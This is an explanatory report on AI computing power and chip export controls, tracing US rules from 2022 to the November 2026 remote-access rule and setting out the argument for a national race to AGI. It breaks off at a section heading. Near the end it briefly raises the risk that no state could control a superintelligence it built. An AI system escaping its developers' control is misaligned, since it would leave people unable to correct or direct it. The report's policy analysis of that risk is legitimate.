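# AI computing power and export controls: should democracies race alone, lead together, or seek agreement with China?

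## Why computing power is the part of AI that governments can control

Export controls on AI chips require exporters to get a government licence before sending the chips, or the machines and software for making them, to certain places or users. The United States and several allies apply these controls mainly to China. The controls matter because advanced AI takes an enormous amount of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in operations, chips or electrical power), and only a few firms in a few allied countries can make the chips that supply it. The governments of those countries therefore have some influence over who builds the most capable AI. People disagree about whether democracies should use that influence to race ahead alone, lead as a group, build independently of both the United States and China, or negotiate with China.

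### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers run text and other data through the model, compare its predictions with the real data, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. All of this is arithmetic, so engineers can count the operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a chip or cluster can perform each second.

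As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Training the model would take a little over four months with 20,000 H100s and about 35 years with 200.

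Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took 2 × 10²¹ operations and training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Our World in Data finds that the computing power used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its highest estimate is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

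An AI model needs chips for training and again every time someone uses it. One answer takes little computing power, but a popular system serves millions of people at once. Extra computing power at this stage can also improve the answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes running many copies of a model in parallel and choosing among the results. A country that had a frontier model (one of the most capable general models existing at a given time) but few chips could not make much use of it.

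Compute is only one of the inputs to AI that Sastry and colleagues list, beside data and algorithms, and all three depend on skilled people. Better algorithms now account for a good deal of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

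Anthropic still needs many chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research also takes chips, whatever the size of any single training run. So the number of computing operations behind a model is a poor guide to its abilities, but the total stock of chips a developer can use still matters a great deal.

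Developers are looking for a better measure of AI capability than computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of "pretraining loss", a score for how well a raw model compresses text. OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed that laboratories use this score to set common limits. It may track capability better than computing power does, but governments can control computing power more easily because customs officers can stop shipments of chips at the border.

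### Why hardware is easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through computing power: people can detect, withhold and measure it, and few firms make the chips that provide it.

Large AI computing clusters are easy to detect because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. They also need building permits and grid connections.

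Governments can withhold computing power because chips are physical goods. While one developer is using a chip, nobody else can, and whoever physically holds it can cut off a user's access. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it almost for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Data is also hard to restrict because it can be copied, though less so than algorithms. Talent is hard to control because civil liberties limit what a government can do, beyond refusing visas, to influence where researchers work and what they think about.

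Computing power can be counted in a way that ideas cannot. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses that figure and the specifications of Nvidia's chips to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, is broadly similar. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by then amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

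Government control over computing power has gaps. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one does not reveal what its computers are working on, and developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites. The biggest gap is that a trained model is a file, which a thief can copy and which anyone can download if the developer releases it as an open-weight model. A single copy runs on fairly modest hardware. Controlling chips can therefore limit who builds advanced AI or uses it at scale, but it does little to stop someone from running a model that already exists.

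### Who makes the chips, and under whose law

The fourth reason, concentration, is the one that export controls exploit. Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology, where each type of good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. A step that so few firms can perform is a chokepoint, because whoever governs those firms can block everyone else's access to what they make.

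The chip supply chain starts with design, which is mostly American. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* estimates that Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google came second, with AMD and Amazon well behind, followed by China's Huawei. Designers depend on specialised software, which MacroPolo rates as another chokepoint, naming the American firms Cadence and Synopsys as suppliers.

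Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. According to MacroPolo, only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung can make chips of the "5-nanometre" generation and beyond at scale, and TSMC alone makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips. (The number is now a label for how advanced the process is, not a measurement.) TSMC also handles advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

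TSMC in turn cannot work without lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML supplies them. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer would need time as well as money to compete.

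A chip factory also needs machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip. The leading makers of these machines are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and Japanese (especially Tokyo Electron). Japan is at least as important for materials. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis from closelooknet, puts Japan's share of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires, at over 90%. The exact figure deserves some caution, but Japan's dominance is well known.

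AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data beside the processor and supplies it fast enough to keep the processor busy. The only large makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that it made up about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025, and forecasts that the HBM shortage will last through 2027.

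Finally, manufacturers build the chips into servers, which are installed in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though not all of their compute is in the United States.

A firm that exports goods needs any licence its own government requires. In the chip supply chain, five governments can therefore require licences before the chips reach a data centre.

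| Step | Leading firms | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, within EU rules |
| Other tools and materials | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
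| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The host country; United States over the American owners |

The United States is strong at both ends of this chain but does not control the middle, where supply has been tightest. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Packaging in Taiwan and memory mostly from South Korea therefore limited the number of AI chips that year.

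### How American law reaches foreign factories

The US government claims authority over an Nvidia chip even if it is made in Taiwan with Korean memory and reaches its buyer without entering the United States. It bases this claim on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

BIS controls exports mainly through licences. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS can grant or refuse a licence, or publish an exception that makes one unnecessary. It also keeps the Entity List of companies and organisations. Exporters need a licence to ship to anyone on it, even for many goods that would not otherwise require one.

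The foreign direct product rule is the most important instrument for controlling chips. It covers foreign goods based on how they were made, although people often describe it as covering goods that contain American technology. A separate rule deals with American content. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US law if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant where at least one essential piece of equipment, which can be testing equipment, is such a product. Second, its destination or customer must be one that the rule covers.

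Two of the rule's several versions matter here. The Entity List version covers a very wide range of goods but applies only to transactions that involve listed firms. The advanced-computing version covers a narrower set of chips and computers but applies to whole countries. It also applies to purchases made anywhere in the world by firms that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there.

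US export controls can also restrict sales by foreign companies. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then placed certain HBM under export controls, which effectively closed the Chinese market to the Korean company's product.

The rule, however, applies to a foreign factory only as long as the factory uses American technology, and each new restriction gives the owner a reason to look for substitutes. Enforcement is also harder abroad, because American officials cannot inspect a plant in Taiwan or the Netherlands without the host government's consent. Where American law does not apply, they can only ask for cooperation.

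Under US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, and that published fundamental research falls outside the licensing rules. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, if someone has held several nationalities, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country counts. An AI laboratory or chip designer that hires a Chinese engineer on a work visa may therefore need a licence before that engineer can see certain designs.

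### Four positions and five questions

Four broad positions compete over what to do with these powers:

- A **national race** is a policy in which one state tries to reach the most advanced AI first, chiefly by its own effort and on its own terms.
- A **coalition of democracies**, with the United States at its head, would pool chips, controls, research or safety rules in order to lead in AI together.
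- A **joint effort by middle powers** (states such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the larger EU members) would build enough capacity of their own that they need not depend on Washington or Beijing.
- An **agreement that includes China** would bind the rivals to common limits on the most dangerous development, with ways for each side to check that the other is complying.

These plans use control over chips for very different ends. Belfield outlines a US-led allied project in which access to chips is the reward for joining, while Al Ramiah and colleagues want chip controls to serve as a "pause button" for the whole world.

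Much of the disagreement is over five questions of fact. The first is whether racing leads developers to spend less time, money and compute on making their systems safe. If it does, racing has a downside beyond the money spent on it. The second is whether the controls hold China back, or whether smuggling, better algorithms and Chinese factories make up the difference. The third is what a leading country does with its lead, the gap in time or capability between it and the next country. It could use the lead to be more cautious or to go faster. The fourth is whether allies can rely on one another, and in particular on the United States, because the coalition and the middle-power plan both depend on this. The fifth is whether China would accept an agreement whose terms outsiders can verify, since an agreement is worth pursuing only if it would.

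## How the United States has controlled AI chips since 2022

American controls on AI chips have changed at least once a year since October 2022, and their purpose has changed too. The Biden administration wanted to deny China the best chips, and it widened the rules as companies found ways around them. In 2025 the Trump administration began to treat the same chips as goods it could let China buy in return for a share of the revenue or Chinese concessions. In November 2026 it moved back towards denial by restricting the computing power that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

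### October 2022: two limits and a way between them

The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking machines. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the aim of keeping advanced computing out of Chinese weapons programmes, military AI and surveillance. The 2022 rule broke with the earlier policy of staying only a generation or two ahead in chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in September 2022 that the United States now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

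A chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The arithmetic score was the chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handled. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, met both conditions. Nvidia cut the A100's data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second without changing its arithmetic speed, and legally sold the result in China as the A800. It later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800.

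Companies complained that they had no time to prepare for the 2022 rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking machines.

### October 2023: how the threshold works

The October 2023 revision dropped the limit on connection speed, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. The revision relied mainly on **total processing performance** (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so without the multiplication a chip's score would depend on which number format its maker quoted.

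Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

On 16-bit numbers the speed halves to about 989 trillion, and the product hardly changes. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The rule does not count this.) The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

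296 × 8 = 2,368

Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs an export licence. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold, and the H20's is about half of it.

BIS also worried that buyers would wire together many smaller chips, so it added a second measure, performance density. This is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 need a licence if their density is at least 1.6, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 need one if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and therefore a density of 2.9. It would have needed a licence if its TPP had been 2,400, but Nvidia had kept it 32 points below that.

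| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The last column shows a weakness of TPP, which counts arithmetic but not memory speed. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and this often limits how fast it can work. The H20 moves data faster than the H100, so it was good for running a frontier model even though it was poor for training one.

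The revision also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, because chips could reach China through them. BIS expected to approve applications for most of these countries, but to refuse them for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country needed a licence wherever it operated, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

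### December 2024: memory and machines

By late 2024 BIS already controlled exports of the chips themselves, and it turned to what China would need to make its own. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and required licences for more chipmaking tools. It also created new foreign direct product rules for some foreign-made tools. A companion rule added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and their investors. The rules took effect on 2 December, but some of the Entity List provisions gave companies until 31 December to comply (Holland & Knight, 2024).

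BIS was still trying to deny China advanced chips without cutting off trade in older ones. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception that allowed limited exports to less advanced chip factories under strict conditions and eight new "red flags" that exporters had to look for in a transaction.

In January 2025 BIS closed another route around its controls, in which a designer with hidden ties to a Chinese company could order AI chips from TSMC under its own name. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set up procedures for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. Factories had to presume that any processor made with a reasonably modern process was a restricted AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an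 approved list, or if a trusted packager confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025 the controls had concentrated on China and on countries through which chips might reach it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January in the last week of the Biden administration, applied to the whole world. It divided countries into three groups:

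- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap.
- China and the other countries under an arms embargo remained subject to a presumption of denial.

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP in total through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s, which is why most accounts put it at 50,000. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap. Companies that met American security standards could apply for a special status that let them build more. BIS had tested this idea in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which offered foreign data centres advance approval so that they would not need a licence for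 each shipment.

The rule was meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to make other countries accept security conditions in return for chips. It also restricted the export of trained models for the first time, by controlling the parameters of the most capable closed models. According to JD Supra, some buyers even in the favoured countries had to promise not to transfer the chips' computing power elsewhere by renting it out.

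Chip companies strongly opposed the rule. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, objected that the government had not formally consulted the industry, and disputed the claim that the rule would not affect most AI technology. Governments in the middle group disliked their placement. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

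The announcement left the text of the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters into a different section, so it was unclear whether the requirement still existed if BIS was ignoring the new section. Exporters asked BIS about this, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the requirement had remained in force throughout, including for subsidiaries outside China.

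### Selling the H20 and the H200

Donald Trump's administration began by tightening controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed an export licence. BIS can use such a letter to impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule, and it did not have to change the TPP limit, which the H20 still met. The letter covered chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

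The policy, which treated the H20 as a security threat, lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks in which the United States was seeking Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

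The 15% payment raised little money. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025. The payment was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

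An exporter who wants this treatment must accept a long list of conditions:

- American customers come first. The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of that product.
- The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, or give such users remote access.
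- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment inside the United States.

The government collects its 25% through a separate tariff, not through the rule itself. President Trump imposed the tariff on certain advanced chips the day before the rule took effect. Chips made in Taiwan incur it when they enter the United States for the required laboratory test. Collecting the money as an import duty avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

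The 50% limit is loose compared with earlier controls. If American customers had received a million H200s, exporters could apply to send 500,000 to China, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland or India through 2027. BIS still has to approve each licence, so actual exports could be lower. But BIS justifies the change as securing the benefits of American leadership in AI, and the conditions mostly protect American supply, whereas the 2022 rule treated China's possession of such chips as the danger.

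The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

Bargaining also shaped the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, which stopped those firms from buying through subsidiaries. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the ownership rule, and China suspended its new controls. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, when BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. A week later BIS issued a major new restriction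 of a different kind.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia or Singapore and receive the results over a network. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

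BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) narrows that freedom. BIS announced the rule on 16 November and published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

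**Remote access.** The rule restricts the rental of computing power indirectly, through licences for chips. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. This applies whichever foreign country the data centre is in, and whether the customer gets access directly or through an intermediary. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. BIS will decide applications case by case.

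"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 333 B200s. At realistic speeds, 758 H100s would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year, about half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 and around a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs for training, and it also applies to companies that rent chips to run models for many users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among "linked data centres", which share resources and work as a unit. The operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a little American content. A Chinese firm could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers.

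Some press reports got the scope wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) placed the restricted data centres in countries under an arms embargo. Under the BIS text, coverage depends on where the customer has its headquarters. The restrictions cover a data centre in Norway that serves a Beijing company, but not one that serves a Norwegian company, unless that company's parent is in Macau or an embargoed country.

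An exemption lets online shops and social media companies continue to rent chips for recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. A Chinese video company could use a large cluster in Singapore to rank videos, but its provider would need a licence before the company trained a chatbot there. Both tasks can run on the same chips, so the provider will have to know what its customer is using them for.

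**The 90-day deadline.** Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the covered companies before the rule was published must get a licence to continue. They have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, after which those without one "face future export restrictions". Johnson also applied the 90 days to pending chip sales, but the rule gives shipments already on their way a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule's claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, and could expose data centres to penalties for business they thought was lawful.

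Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one even if its data centre has no Chinese customers.

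The rule requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers closely, including any indirect ownership or control from Macau or an embargoed country. It also tightens the January 2025 presumption about chips from outside designers. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence, the factory and the packager now have fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless. The change is aimed at companies that would design an AI chip in one country and have it made in another.

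The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had decided eighteen months earlier not to enforce. It keeps some of the old rule's ambition, as BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American system. The commerce secretary can now change countries' status one at a time, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule sorted them in advance.

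Suppliers and banks reacted before the first deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver existing orders there, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

### Three bills in Congress

The November rule does not cover chips supplied to data centres in the United States, because these are not exports. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The statute behind the controls gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within foreign countries, so the rule had to attach its conditions to the movement of chips.

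The **Remote Access Security Act** would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation.

The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. If those countries did not do so by a deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

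The **Chip Security Act**, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, is also pending. It would require advanced chips to include a way to confirm which country they are in, and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. Its sponsors want to catch smuggled chips after the exporter has shipped them, when licences alone are of little use.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS decide whether to use its new power. The other two bills would require the government to act, which would make it harder for a president to offer looser controls in a trade negotiation.

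## The case for a national race to lead in AI

Supporters of a national race think the first country to build the most advanced AI will gain so much power that the United States cannot afford to come second. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI may give its owner decisive military and economic power.
2. A rival, in practice China, will build it whatever the United States does.
3. An authoritarian winner would be worse for the world than an American one.
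4. One state acts faster and keeps secrets better than a group of states.
5. Therefore the United States should get there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

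Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

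The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for winning a race, but mainly a race for customers. The plan, as quoted in Asia Times, states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. A race to AGI might have an end point, but competition for market share does not, so a country can lead in one while losing the other.

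### Would advanced AI be decisive?

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, he imagines billions of artificial scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition's technology gave it in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence might even let a country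 destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, using swarms of tiny drones, sensors that find submarines, and missile defences built by the thousand in robot factories.

The nuclear claim matters most, because nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter a stronger one, and Iraq had none. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the claim, arguing that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Other sceptics cited in the paper point out that a brilliant weapon design still has to go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would remove much of the production bottleneck, and that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without new factories.

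Nobody can settle this claim from experience, but the economic half has somewhat more support, at least in expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

### Would China build it anyway?

Aschenbrenner expects China to make an extraordinary effort "if and when" the Communist Party comes to believe in AGI. He says China could succeed by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

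By 2024 China could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. He thought China could afford this, since processors account for only 50–60% of a data centre's cost. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also considered security at American laboratories so poor that stealing their algorithms would be trivial.

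Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, which is the best objection to the case for racing. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the Manhattan Project idea, says in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States should assume Chinese progress may surprise it at any time and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to warn it. Aschenbrenner adds that Google looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

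These are good reasons to prepare for a Chinese effort, but weaker reasons to start a race before there is one. If China would reach AGI by stealing research from American laboratories, every poorly guarded American breakthrough helps it get there sooner. Aschenbrenner accepts this, which is why he wants to lock down the laboratories very soon. His argument for speed depends on that security, so it fails when others repeat it without the security.

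### Would an authoritarian winner be worse?

Most people in a democracy will readily grant this. Kuiken says, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Aschenbrenner gives a reason that does not depend on American values being the right ones. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a political system that can discover and correct its mistakes. Past dictators had to fear coups and popular revolts, but one with robot soldiers and police programmed to obey perfectly might never lose power.

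But an obedient robot army would serve an American president just as well. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he relies on courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the original Manhattan Project, however, and generals can refuse an order only if the army still needs them. The case for trusting America with superintelligence therefore depends on safeguards that nobody has yet designed.

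Rendall and colleagues raise a different objection, that the winner's form of government matters only if the winner controls what it has built. When Axios asked Kuiken about this danger, he said that there were risks to confront along the way and that he would rather the US government had the capability. His preference about who should own AGI doesn't answer the question of whether anyone could control it.

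### Would one state do better than several?

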